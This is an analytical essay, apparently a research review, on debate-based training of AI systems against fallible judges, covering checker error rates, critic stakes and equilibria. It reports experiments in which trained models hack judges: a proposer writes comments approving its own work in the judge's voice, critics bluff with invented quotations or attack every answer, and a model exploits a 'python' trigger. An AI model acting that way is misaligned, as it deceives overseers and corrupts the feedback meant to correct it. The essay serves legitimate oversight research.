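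The third and fourth rows have the same a − b, but the model learned more with the strict checker than with the lenient one. The equation accounts for this difference. For a problem that the model gets wrong 87 percent of the time, σ is about 0.19 with the strict checker and 0.44 with the lenient one, so the strict checker pushes the model towards correct programs more than twice as hard. Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference with their formula for late in training, but that formula favours the lenient checker, which never rejects a correct program.

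The title refers to a further prediction that noise should slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as a exceeds b. The experiments were too short to confirm this, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. The prediction also assumes that the model sometimes writes a correct program, since otherwise training has no correct programs to reinforce. The prediction changes if developers penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, as they often do. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a smaller a − b permanently leaves more wrong answers.

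### When a exceeds b and training still fails

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found that the sign of a − b usually sets the direction of learning when errors are random. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 72 percent on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40 percent of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception to the pattern, collapsing when 30 percent were reversed although a − b was still 0.4.

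A judge that does well on average can also be reliably wrong on some questions. If the answer key is wrong on a question, the checker rejects every correct answer to it and accepts a particular wrong one, so b exceeds a on that question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on data with faulty answers. Five refinements of the training algorithm did no better than the standard version, and accuracy on a set of hard competition problems began to collapse after 400 steps.

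The most direct challenge comes from judging errors that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that accepted every correct answer and any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and then usually did the sum correctly. Its progress stopped early because the checker now accepted everything and so gave no further training signal. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent under a perfect checker.

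This checker never rejected a correct answer, so a was 1 throughout and b could not exceed it. The model collapsed anyway, for the same reason that applied to the proposer who had to choose a method before knowing whether it would work. At the start, the models got about one sum in five right, so careful arithmetic earned roughly 0.2 per attempt, while writing "python" earned 1 every time. The equation from Rad and colleagues doesn't account for this because it assumes that the checker accepts all wrong answers at the same rate.

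A lower b does not make a checker safer either. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct number, and training levelled off. They then halved the range so that the checker accepted near misses on one side only. This lowered its initial error rate, but the results got worse, especially for one of the two models. The one-sided errors probably taught the model to overshoot or undershoot.

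A model has to stumble on a judge's error before training can teach the model to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues found that triggers that were rare at the start and appeared mostly alongside wrong answers became rarer and did no harm. This may be why Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, saw little damage from the errors in a real set of software tests. Zhang trained the same small model twice on the same problems, once with the original tests, about three per problem, and once with about a hundred newer ones. The original tests always accept the same wrong programs, so these errors do not average out. After 400 steps, the two versions differed by 0.2 percentage points on new problems, and the share of rewards going to wrong programs had not grown. About half of those programs contained real bugs, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same faults. Zhang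 makes no claim about larger models or longer training, where there are more chances to find an error that training can reinforce.

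## Whether a debater can concede, and what a stake would change

When both parties to the escrow dispute play honestly, the judge never hears a case, and even a seller who kept the lamp would forfeit. In debate training, the judge rules on every question, partly because a debater who knows it is wrong usually gains nothing by conceding. Each of his mistakes therefore rewards the wrong debater.

### A critic with nothing to lose

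Suppose the proposer receives a reward r between 0 and 1 and the critic receives 1 − r, as in Kenton and colleagues' training. The judge accepts true answers with probability a and false ones with probability b. A critic that attacks a true answer earns 1 − a on average, and one that attacks a false answer earns 1 − b. A critic that concedes earns nothing, because the proposer gets the full reward.

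With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, attacking earns the critic 0.3 against a true answer and 0.7 against a false one. Conceding earns 0, so a critic that knows the answer is right still does best by inventing an objection. Only a judge who never rejects a true answer would remove this incentive. The proposer has a similar incentive to defend a false answer, because withdrawing it earns nothing and defending it might work.

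Debaters who are each assigned an answer also cannot concede. In the transcript format of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), each debater argues for its own answer in every round. Elasky and colleagues' format is an exception because the critic can agree with the proposer and share the win.

### The stake that separates true answers from false ones

We can work out what a stake would do from the same two acceptance rates. Let the critic either concede for a reward of 0 or attack, in which case it gains w if the judge rejects the answer and loses s if he accepts it. The critic should concede to true answers and attack false ones:

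$$w(1-a)-sa<0<w(1-b)-sb\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{1-a}{a}<\frac{s}{w}<\frac{1-b}{b}$$

This is also the range for a buyer whose seller contests every complaint, because a proposer in a debate defends every answer it gives. The table shows three judges, with the prize w set at 1:

| Judge | Stake must be above | Stake must be below | Stake tried | Average gain from attacking a true answer | Average gain from attacking a false answer |
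|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.7, b = 0.3 | 0.43 | 2.33 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.4 | 2.33 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The judge in the second row rejects most answers, true or false, so attacking usually wins, and the stake has to be several times the prize to deter attacks on true answers. With a stake of 1, the critic would gain 0.6 on average by attacking a true answer. In the third row, a is below b, so the two limits cross and no stake works. The stake in the table makes the critic attack true answers and concede to false ones. No stake works when a and b are equal, either.

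A stake in the right range also gives the proposer a stronger reason to be honest. With the first judge, the proposer's average reward for a true answer rises from 0.7 to 1, because the critic now concedes, while the reward for a false answer stays at 0.3. With the second judge, the reward for a true answer rises from 0.2 to 1, while the reward for a false one stays at 0.1.

The critic can be rewarded for conceding instead of penalized for a failed attack. Adding s to all three of its rewards doesn't change its choices, and it then receives w + s for a successful attack, s for conceding and nothing for a failed attack. With the first judge, a critic that receives 1 for a successful attack should receive between 0.3 and 0.7 for conceding.

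So far, the critic has known whether the answer is true. If it is unsure, the stake determines how much doubt is enough for it to attack. With the first judge and a stake of 1, the critic attacks if it thinks the answer has less than a 50 percent chance of being true. That threshold rises to 92 percent with a stake of 0.5 and falls to 8 percent with a stake of 2. A developer who worries more about missed errors than about false alarms would choose a smaller stake.

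A single large deposit held over many debates would penalize honest critics if the first adverse verdict forfeited all of it. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that players in a repeated game can build up a deposit in small payments and will cooperate to get it back, but its players can see everything the others did. In debate, a critic that attacks only false answers still loses 30 percent of its attacks before the first judge, so after ten attacks it would have a 97 percent chance of having lost the deposit.

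### What the two sides could gain by cooperating

Under the original rule, the two rewards add up to 1, so one debater can gain only at the other's expense. With a prize and a stake of 1, the rewards add up to 1 after a concession or a successful attack and to 0 after a failed attack. The debaters now share an interest in avoiding failed attacks, and the critic can do so by conceding everything. This is a particular risk when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, if training leads it to favour the combined reward.

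A large prize creates the opposite danger, because the proposer could make a mistake on purpose so that the critic can collect for finding it. TrueBit prevents this with deposits. At most half of a solver's deposit goes to challengers, so a solver who submits a wrong answer and has an accomplice expose it loses more than the accomplice can win.

The developer could restore the constant total by giving the critic's lost stake to the proposer, but the proposer would then earn 2 whenever it survived an attack. With the first judge, a true answer would earn the proposer 1.4 on average if the critic attacked it and only 1 if the critic conceded, so the proposer would gain by making its true answers look wrong.

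### Why an honest critic stops checking

If the stake works, the proposer learns to give true answers. A critic that expects only true answers can then concede to all of them without reading any. This is the verifier's dilemma again, and Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove that payments alone can't remove it. Their theorem covers any verification game with three properties:

- The verifier reports either "success" or "fail".
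- An honest check of honest work always gives "success".
- Checking costs something.

In such a game, no system of payments has an equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers are always honest. Suppose there were one. Since the prover is honest, a verifier who checks the work will always report success. If she sent the same report without checking, everyone would receive the same payments and she would save the effort of checking. She therefore gains by being lazy, so this was not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to a critic if we replace "success" with "concede".

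The theorem doesn't rule out equilibria in which the players randomize. Suppose the first judge decides disputes with a prize and a stake of 1. A check always reveals whether the answer is true but lowers the critic's payoff by 0.02, and the extra effort of answering honestly lowers the proposer's by 0.1. Each false answer the critic finds earns it 0.4 on average, so checking is worthwhile only if at least 5 percent of answers are false. The proposer is indifferent between honesty and lying when the critic checks one answer in seven, because lying then lowers its expected reward by 1/7 × 0.7 = 0.1, the same amount it saves in effort. In equilibrium, 5 percent of answers are false, and 90 percent of those are accepted because the critic didn't check or the judge sided with the proposer.

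Multiplying the critic's prize and stake by ten cuts the share of false answers to 0.5 percent, but no finite payment brings it to zero. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about penalties in general. A critic that can't profit from conceding has less reason to be lazy, because it can always gain by reading an answer closely, even if it finds only an objection that the judge might believe.

### Planting errors for the critic to find

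Paying people to check answers doesn't ensure that they do, so TrueBit instead pays jackpots for finding planted errors. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed the system so that verifiers can't predict which answers contain these errors.

A solver in TrueBit prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one, and commits to them by posting a fingerprint of each. A random draw then decides which one he must submit. The draw combines a secret number he fixed beforehand with data from the next blockchain block, so he can't influence the result. Verifiers have to decide whether to challenge before he reveals the secret number. If they challenge a planted error, the customer still receives the correct answer.

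Because solvers submit only one planted error per thousand tasks, the jackpot has to be at least a thousand times the cost of a check. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of five to fifty times the cost of the task.

A developer could plant false answers in a critic's training in the same way. She knows which answers she planted, so she can reward the critic for finding them without consulting the judge, whose errors then don't dilute the reward. If each check reduces the critic's reward by 0.02 and one answer in twenty is a plant, a bonus above 0.4 makes checking worthwhile. If only one in a thousand is a plant, the bonus has to exceed 20.

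But the critic must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones. That is easy in TrueBit, where the verifiers see only a fingerprint and the solver can use any wrong answer. It is harder in a debate, where the critic reads the whole answer. If the developer plants arithmetic slips and the proposer's own mistakes are errors of reasoning, the critic can earn the bonus by looking only for those slips.

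Zhao and colleagues also plant errors, but they pay each verifier according to how her report compares with another verifier's, so nobody has to know the truth about every case. In their worked example with two verifiers, checking and reporting honestly earns between about 0.2 and 0.5 units after costs. Every other strategy loses money if the other verifier is honest and fewer than 4.5 percent of provers cheat. But according to their payment table, two verifiers who both report that all is well without looking would receive about 2.1 units each and have no costs. As with the Kleros jurors, doing nothing is also an equilibrium, and here it pays better than honesty.

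### Debaters who expect to win

A stake influences a debater only through the debater's beliefs about its chance of winning. With a stake s and a prize w, the critic attacks whenever it thinks that chance is above s/(w + s), which is one half when the stake equals the prize. An overconfident critic will attack when it should concede.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested how well language models judge their chances of winning a debate. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, held 60 debates on policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its probability of winning. Since one side wins and the other loses, accurate estimates would average 50 percent. The models averaged 72.9 percent after their opening speeches, before they had seen the other side's case, and 83.3 percent after their last. In 61.7 percent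 of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75 percent.

A critic that gave itself a 72.9 percent chance of winning against every answer would attack unless the stake were at least 2.7 times the prize. At 83.3 percent, the stake would have to be about five times the prize. With the judge who accepts 70 percent of true answers and 30 percent of false ones, an accurate critic stops attacking false answers once the stake reaches 2.33 times the prize. Any stake large enough to make either overconfident critic concede to true answers would therefore also deter an accurate critic from attacking false ones.

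Telling the models their odds reduced their overconfidence. When the models debated copies of themselves, their confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When Prasad and Nguyen also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, their confidence rose only from 50.0 to 57.1 percent, and no debate ended with both sides above 75 percent. If the critic's confidence were 57.1 percent, a stake of 1.4 times the prize would be enough to make it concede. Because confidence grew as the debates went on, a developer should probably offer the critic the chance to concede before it starts to argue.

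These figures have three limitations. Neither side of a policy motion is the true one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's confidence falls when it defends a false claim. The models are also well over a year old. Most importantly, Prasad and Nguyen asked the models for estimates but did not train them. In training, a critic that loses 0.4 on average when it attacks a true answer will learn to attack fewer true answers, whatever chance of winning it reports. Overconfidence is therefore a bigger obstacle for debaters that are only told about the stake than for debaters trained on it.

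### People who would rather lose money than give in

The economics paper *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) tested how students in Melbourne behaved in a similar contest, where they traded under rules that punish lying. The seller could make a good worth 260 to the buyer. Both knew its value, but the price depended on the value the buyer announced. An honest announcement of 260 set the price at 190, and an announcement of 240 set it at 175.

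The seller could challenge the announcement, in which case the buyer immediately paid a fine of 250 and was offered the good for 5 more than the value he had announced. If he accepted, the seller received both the price and the fine. If he refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 250.

A buyer who has announced 240 should accept the offer of 245, since he has already paid the fine and the good is worth 260 to him. The seller can foresee this and should challenge the lie, so the buyer should tell the truth in the first place. As in the escrow dispute, nobody should ever incur the penalties.

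The students behaved very differently. After sellers had made the more valuable good, buyers slightly understated its value 54 percent of the time. Sellers challenged fewer than 30 percent of such small lies. When sellers challenged a lie, buyers refused the offer in 64 of 79 cases. On average, a buyer and seller together earned 7 per trade, compared with a predicted 140 under these rules and 90 without them. When Fehr and colleagues later let either party opt out before each trade, 65 percent of pairs did.

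Refusing the offer cost a buyer only 15 but cost the seller 745, because she paid 250 instead of receiving 495. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) calculate in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that a buyer will refuse if he is willing to give up a little over two cents to take a dollar from the seller. Sellers seem to have understood this, since those who thought the buyer was likely to accept were 60 percentage points more likely to challenge a small lie than those who thought he never would. The fines therefore discouraged the honest party from challenging and did little to make the dishonest one give in. With smaller fines, buyers still refused 65 percent of the time after small lies.

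Spite costs more in the escrow contract, at least with a good judge. Suppose the price and the stake are both 100 euros, and a seller who kept the lamp refuses to forfeit only because he wants to hurt the buyer. If the judge errs 10 percent of the time, contesting costs the seller 80 euros on average and the buyer 20, so the seller pays four euros for each euro of harm. If the judge errs 45 percent of the time, it costs the seller 10 euros and the buyer 90, so he pays about 11 cents for each euro of harm. An error rate just below one half satisfies Schwartzbach's theorem, but a mildly resentful seller might still refuse to forfeit.

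Fehr and colleagues then changed the rules so that resentment would help the honest side. The buyer and seller simultaneously announce a value, and if they disagree, the seller pays her fine immediately. A seller who told the truth now has a grievance when she decides whether to challenge, and a refusal can no longer trigger her fine. At the original prices and fines, a seller who expected the buyer to refuse would have challenged under the old rules only if she was willing to pay 1.27 dollars to take one dollar from him, whereas under the new rules 52 cents is enough. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports that a redesigned mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

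An AI critic might behave like these buyers for a different reason. Under the rewards r and 1 − r, the critic gains whatever the proposer loses, so a critic that wants a high reward and one that wants the proposer to lose would act the same way in training. If a developer added a stake only after such training, the critic that wants the proposer to lose might keep attacking true answers even though doing so now lowered its own reward.

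## Whether the judge's error rate holds while debaters train against it

The conditions on γ, a and b all assume that the judge's error rates are fixed, but training can change them. Each verdict makes the kind of answer that won more common, so even a judge that never changes soon faces answers unlike those used to measure its error rates. In 2026, several researchers tracked a judge's errors while models trained against it. They chose tasks with known answers but kept those answers out of the reward, so they could see when the winning answer was wrong.

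### One player and a fixed judge

Without an opponent, b can rise quickly. Zhou had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, write four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions and judge them itself without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94 percent of its own answers to new questions, up from 72 percent, but only about 20 percent were correct, the same as before. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. In one of the three runs, b rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while a stayed at about 0.96, so a − b fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The untrained model accepted the new wrong answers nearly as often, so b rose more because the answers had changed than because the judge had.

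Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept the judges frozen, meaning that their weights never changed, and trained even smaller models against them on questions of the same kind. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 percent of correct answers at the start. The table shows what happened to a model with half a billion parameters, which answered 33 percent of new problems correctly before training:

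| Judge | b before training | b in steps 101–150 | Correct on new problems at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.47 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.28 | 0.76 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.27 | 0.86 | 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.27 | 0.89 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.91 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.45 | 0.99 | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.43 | 0.99 | 2% |

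Before training, all seven judges had a above one half and b below it, which satisfies the conditions for every contest in the earlier table. After training, only one still had b below one half. For the last two judges, a − b could be at most 0.01, even if they accepted every correct answer. The model's accuracy fell further the higher b went.

Most of the wrong answers that won looked like ordinary solutions. In one example, a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wang trained was asked how many pictures three children had drawn in total. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted the answer. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less often, but judges of about the same size from different families were fooled at very different rates. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the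 true answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, whereas training against a judge never produced a gain that Wang could detect.

### Adding a critic

Earlier debate training had given reason for optimism. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to defend assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. But the researchers had trained the judge for its role, and a debater with an assigned answer can't learn to give better answers.

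Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67 percent of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

One experiment compared three ways of training a model. In the single-player method, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it. In debate, the same model also played the critic. In the third method, a program checked each answer against the true one, to show how much the model could learn from a perfect judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent for the single player, 74.7 percent for debate and 77.3 percent with true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the accuracy that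 the single player lost because the judge was fallible.

The difference of two percentage points is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than Kenton and colleagues' headline probability of 99.87 percent suggests. They acknowledge that they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent when calculating this figure. They also pooled three single-player runs and four debate runs with different settings, and had only one run with true answers.

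After the peak, the single player's accuracy fell even as its reward kept rising, while the accuracy of the model trained by debate levelled off near its best. This difference matters more than the peak itself because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so she can't stop training there.

The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is related to a and b by

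$$\text{MCC}=(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where p is the share of solutions that are correct and q is the share the judge accepts. The MCC fell steadily in single-player training and stayed stable for much longer under debate. If p and q were both above one half, a − b must have fallen by an even larger proportion than the MCC for the single player, because p was falling and q rising, which makes the square root larger.

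The single player learned to write comments that approved its own work in the voice of the judge or an absent opponent. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? The model argued that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and that letter 9 would always come next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities:

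$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

The judge repeated the model's reasoning and accepted 128. With a real critic, the model did not develop the habit of impersonating the judge, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. It did so at first, though it sometimes exposed the deception by mentioning the instruction. Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it, presumably because correct solutions won more often. They call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one prompted to deceive.

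### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. They report that in early runs without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy then collapsed. When a critic wins regardless of the answer, a and b both approach zero, and the proposer's reward no longer depends on whether its answer is right.

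They fixed this by penalizing the critic for going over 50, 100 or 150 words, without limiting its private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless developers constrain the players. They also see a drawback to length limits, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

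Limiting the critic's words didn't make it honest. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, for example by asking whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won one or two of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

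Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic if it makes the proposer more accurate, because they keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They were less happy that the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule in its favour.

A further experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Perhaps the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or the judge rarely changed its mind.

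They then made the judge worse by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The single player hacked this judge sooner. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the proposer's solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Under debate, the weakened judge was much less reliable than the standard judge. Giving the proposer a rebuttal raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of the standard judge without one, but made no difference with the standard judge. The rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations, but the weakened judge went back to examining the mathematics.

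### A judge that rejects correct answers

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic hacked the judge and the proposer improved anyway. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B working on problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of two formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic objected, the proposer replied, and the critic responded again.

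After about 50 training steps, the judge rejected a rapidly growing share of correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer format, it often agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also came to reject more correct solutions, but later in training. Untrained critics, like those in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, tend to lower b instead.

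Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, it ended between the level the model reached without a critic and the level it reached with true answers.

That looks odd if we judge the judge by its overall error rate, but it fits the condition that a exceed b. Take the earlier example of a judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If 90 percent of the solutions are correct, this judge gives the right verdict on only

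$$0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.9=0.36$$

of them. It is wrong 64 percent of the time, well above Schwartzbach's threshold, but the proposer still does better by being right. The rising accuracy suggests that a stayed above b in the experiment too. If the critic had gone on to win every debate, the two rates would have met at zero and the proposer would have had nothing to learn from.

Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not its critique was honest, and let it speak last. They suggested a large penalty for any critique that the proposer can show to be spurious, and closing statements that both sides write simultaneously. The penalty would work much like a stake for the critic and has the same weakness, because whoever decides which critiques are spurious is likely to be the judge the critic has already learned to fool.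 Wells and colleagues were unsure whether such repairs would produce robust rules or only subtler failures. They present their main results, which come from a single training run of each type, as preliminary.

### Why the two experiments differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how hard the task was. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and Wells and colleagues had to cap each of its responses at 768 tokens (word fragments) to leave room for improvement. When 90 percent of solutions are correct, a critic has a real mistake to find in only one debate out of ten. In the other nine, it can win only by misleading the judge, so training mostly teaches it to mislead. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of the solutions were wrong even near the peak, so a critic that looked for real errors had many more chances to find one.

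The judges also differed in quality. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could solve two thirds of the problems on its own and often worked through the solution step by step. When they weakened this judge, their critic began to bluff much as Wells and colleagues' critic had.

The word limits also differed. Kenton and colleagues' critic had at most 150 words to make its case, while the critic in the other experiment had up to 768 tokens per speech and, in the longer format, two speeches. Having the last word matters less than it might seem, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also spoke last in their main experiment, and their judge held up.

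Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time across both set-ups. Kenton and colleagues changed the judge's strength separately, and they removed the word limit only in preliminary runs. In those runs, accuracy collapsed when the critic came to dominate, whereas in Wells and colleagues' results it kept rising. The difference may be one of degree. Correct solutions can still do better than wrong ones when the critic wins 90 percent of its debates, but there is very little room for this when it wins nearly all of them. Accuracy might also have collapsed in a longer run with the weaker judge.

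### Does the critic have to be trained?

Training two players is slow and hard to balance. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch of debates trained the proposer to write better solutions. If an untrained critic did as well, much of this trouble would be unnecessary.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, tested this with best-of-n selection, a cheaper substitute for training. The model writes n solutions and keeps the one the judge scores highest. As n grows, selection has more chances to find a solution the judge wrongly scores highly, but the model never changes. To include a critic, the group generated 50 critiques of each solution and scored the solution by how well it survived the most damaging ones. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 rebuttals to each critique, each question took about 52,500 calls to Claude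 Sonnet 4.6 and cost roughly $500.

The main experiments used 28 questions from programming, ARC-AGI visual puzzles, and formal proofs in the language Lean. When the judge worked alone, selecting the solutions it rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming questions but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming and proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones added almost nothing. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where letting the proposer think longer worked better.

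In a follow-up, the group found that extra critiques helped mainly because the judge's scores could be averaged across them, which cancels some of the noise. Searching for the harshest critique helped little except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

One of the group's own examples shows how loosely a verdict can depend on the argument behind it. A solution gave a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M:

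$$NM(NM+N-1)$$

The formula is wrong. With two arms of length 1, it gives 6, but the true answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other. In a weak critique, the critic miscalculated this case as 6 and concluded that the formula had passed by accident, and the judge still gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic miscalculated it as 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The judge reached the right verdict because the second critic's wrong answer happened to differ from the formula's.

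Other evidence favours training the critic. Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better than no critic in their preliminary runs. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic together on factual writing and programming, and the trained critics were more effective than fixed ones. The two sets of results could be compatible. Best-of-n selection can only choose among outputs the model already tends to produce, and it treats each question separately. A model in training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on thousands of others, as the single player did when it impersonated the judge. A fixed critic may be enough until the proposer learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that it applied too little pressure to reveal the value of a better critic.

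### Prover-estimator debate with real models

In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and the estimator gives each a probability. The protocol's guarantees apply to an equilibrium, and Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether training reaches it in *When Debate Fails*. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages of text, and larger commercial models checked the final subclaims. They updated the estimator five times for every prover update, in line with the theoretical recommendation that the estimator adapt faster.

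Neither player learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and the prover's behaviour barely changed. The larger models did not show clear improvement either. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near one half.

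Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what this kind of training can learn, and that the failure isn't only a matter of scale. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the incentives from the effect of scale. A prover that writes incoherent subclaims never offers the stable argument that the theorem requires. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They kept the debates short to save computing power, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The experiment does show that a good equilibrium doesn't help if training can't get started. It provides little evidence about judge hacking, because a prover that hardly changes can't learn to exploit the judge.

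### Tasks without an answer key

All of these training experiments measure success on tasks whose answers a program or an answer key can check. Developers want to use debate for tasks without such answers, such as open-ended research or judging whether code will be easy to maintain. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder on such tasks to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

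The strongest defence in these experiments also depends on having an exact answer. Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers, down from 72 percent when it was only told to recompute the answer. When Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, training produced no judge hacking. But a judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject every correct answer to a problem it gets wrong. Kenton and colleagues' judge would reject correct answers on up to a third of their problems, which are the ones where a stronger model has the most to contribute. An essay or a research plan may have no single answer to match.

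Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models on tasks of this kind and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of ground truth. But Zhou found that after a model trained to satisfy three judges from different families at once, a larger judge not used in training accepted 85 percent of its wrong answers, up from 56 percent before. If the more powerful model shared the training judges' weaknesses, debate would appear to work even as the proposer learned to exploit those weaknesses.

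## How often human and model judges side with the truth

Debate training starts from the judge's existing error rate. Several research groups have measured that rate using ordinary language models as debaters, which nobody had trained to persuade the judge, so their figures describe the error rate before training changes the arguments the judge sees.

### People who read one debate

Carro and colleagues' debates about little-known technologies covered ten subjects, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft, with ten pairs of true and false statements on each. In the main condition, 92 people picked the statement they believed, read a debate about the pair, and picked again. Before reading, 41.3 percent were right, which is worse than guessing, and afterwards 57.6 percent were. Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned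 a single AI adviser who argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

An accuracy of 57.6 percent makes γ about 0.42. In the escrow contract, a judge with this error rate would need a stake λ in the range

$$0.74x<\lambda<1.36x$$

where x is the price. For a 100-euro lamp, that is 74 to 136 euros. With a stake of 100, a dishonest move in the dispute would cost 15 euros on average, compared with 80 euros when the judge errs one time in ten.

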